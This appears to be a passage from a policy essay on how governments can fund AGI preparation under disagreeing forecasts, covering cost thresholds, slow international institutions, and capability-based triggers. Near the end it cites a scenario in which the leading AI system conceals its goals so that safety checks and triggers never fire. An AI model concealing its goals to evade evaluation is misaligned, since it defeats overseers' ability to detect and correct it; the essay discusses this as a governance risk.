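At a cost of €200 million, the forecasters give the same advice even though their medians are 20 years apart, so the minister does not need to resolve their disagreement. They also agree with each other at €2 billion. At €1 billion their advice differs, and better evidence could be worth paying for.

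The minister can also start from a measure's cost and work out how likely AGI must be for the measure to be worth funding. If the threshold is 1%, the minister then has to judge whether a reasonable person could put the chance lower than that. The answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A measure with a 1% threshold that protects against arrival by then would be worth funding even if the true chance were a tenth of the panel's estimate, or about 2%.

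In practice, preparation rarely averts the whole loss, and if it averts only half, the required probability doubles. Many measures are also useful without AGI, and the government should subtract that benefit from the cost. If the benefit exceeds the cost, the measure is worth funding whatever the forecast. In 2024, GO-Science named three "low regret" areas: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use AI safely, and international collaboration. Bias and a lack of skills are already problems, so work on them should be worthwhile even without AGI. Collaboration is less certain to be worthwhile, because a country may have to make concessions to reach an agreement.

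The size of the loss is also a guess, often a worse one than the probability. If someone claims that AGI could cause a loss of €100 trillion, a €1 billion programme passes a cost-benefit test at any probability above one in 100,000. Almost any precaution could be justified this way, including ones that don't work. A government that faces such claims has to compare measures by how much each would reduce the danger.

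### Seven years to a full report

In the emergency team example, preparation takes months, but international institutions take much longer. Guterres proposed the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. It consulted more than 2,000 people, received over 250 written submissions, and published its final report in September 2024. The scientific panel that followed it is due to publish its first full report in 2027.

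Getting from a proposal for advice to a full scientific report will thus have taken about seven years, and the report will not bind anyone. A treaty with inspectors would probably take longer. Future efforts could be faster, though, since almost half of the seven years passed before the advisory body existed, and the scientific panel needed only weeks to write its preliminary report.

Forecasts can change a lot in seven years. By the end of 2024, the Metaculus median for the first "general" AI had dropped to 2031. An official who waited for that forecast before starting a seven-year process would not finish until 2031, when, according to the forecast, there would be an even chance that AGI had already arrived.

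When preparation is slow, the rule needs a correction. Suppose a new institution takes seven years to build. If governments start at the end of 2026, it will be ready at the end of 2033, and if they start three years later, at the end of 2036. The earlier start makes a difference only if AGI arrives between those two dates. If AGI comes sooner, the institution is too late either way, and if it comes later, the institution is ready either way. So

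*p* = *F*(2036) − *F*(2033)

where *F*(*t*) is the chance that AGI arrives by the end of year *t*. Here *C* is the extra cost of starting three years early. With invented forecasts, the results are:

| Forecaster's median | AGI by end of 2033 | AGI by end of 2036 | Chance that the early start helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 85% | 88% | 3% |
| 2040 | 15% | 29% | 14% |
| 2060 | 6% | 9% | 3% |

If *C*/*L* is 5%, only the forecaster with a median of 2040 should want to start now. The one who expects AGI by 2030 has as little reason to start as the one who expects it in 2060, because the institution would probably not be finished in time. People who think AGI is very near should press for measures that governments can complete in months, such as an emergency team or an agreement among a few countries. Delegates who disagree about dates may therefore need different policies, not just different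 amounts of the same one.

### Promises that wait for a capability

A government can also decide now what it will do once AI reaches a stated level of ability, without predicting when that will happen. For example, a law might require a developer to restrict access to a model within 30 days of independent testers finding that it can attack a power grid without human help. The EU's computing threshold works in a similar way, as would the risk levels that the experts for the UN Council of Presidents proposed. GO-Science advises departments to ask what they would need to measure to know which scenario they are heading towards, and a rule of this kind would add a duty to act on the measurement.

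Some AI companies have set triggers for themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to guard its newest model against theft and against misuse to make weapons. GO-Science cites this as a case of AI crossing a critical threshold. Anthropic's own claim was weaker. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. Acting on that basis was sensible, because a company that had to prove the danger first could delay the protections by testing slowly.

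Triggers are much less useful when the response is slow. Suppose governments want an institution in place by the time AI can complete software tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. If the institution takes seven years to build and the task length doubles every seven months, that length will double 12 times before the institution is ready, growing by a factor of 4,096. Governments would have had to start when AI could manage tasks of about two and a half minutes, which is less than GPT-4 could do in 2023, and few of them would have seen such a system as a reason to start building an institution.

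If the response takes one year, the trigger can be much closer to the danger. It should go off at about 51 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and at about 21 hours if it is four. Setting a trigger still requires a forecast, but only for the next year or so, a period over which forecasters have done better. Governments can shorten the response by doing the slow parts in advance. They can hire inspectors, pass the law and agree on the tests now, and delay only the restrictions until the trigger goes off.

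The signal can also come late because developers see a model's abilities before anyone else does. A law that requires testing only before public release would miss a model that a company already uses for its own research. Testing at set points during development would help, but companies would have to give outsiders access to unfinished models.

Tests can be disputed because the software around a model can determine whether a trigger goes off, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. GO-Science raises a more basic problem in a list of shocks that departments should consider. It suggests that governments may expect checks on AI systems to work, but that it might be impossible to evaluate a general intelligence across all its applications. In the Take-Off scenario, the leading system conceals its goals and fixes seem to work, so a trigger that depended on catching the system misbehaving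 might never go off.

Whoever sets a trigger may also change it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a company that stops alone may only lose its place to a less careful rival. But competition is likely to be fiercest when models are becoming dangerous, which is when the pledge was supposed to apply.

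A trigger written into law is harder to rewrite, and a government can make it harder still by requiring an outside body to approve any change and by keeping the old threshold for models already in development. It should not forbid changes altogether, since tests go out of date. A law that covered all the leading developers would also weaken the argument about rivals, at least within one country. Between countries, each government would need a way to check that the others were complying. In GO-Science's most cooperative scenario, Augmented Growth, allies agree on shared safety standards by 2030 but still struggle to confirm that everyone is following the standards.
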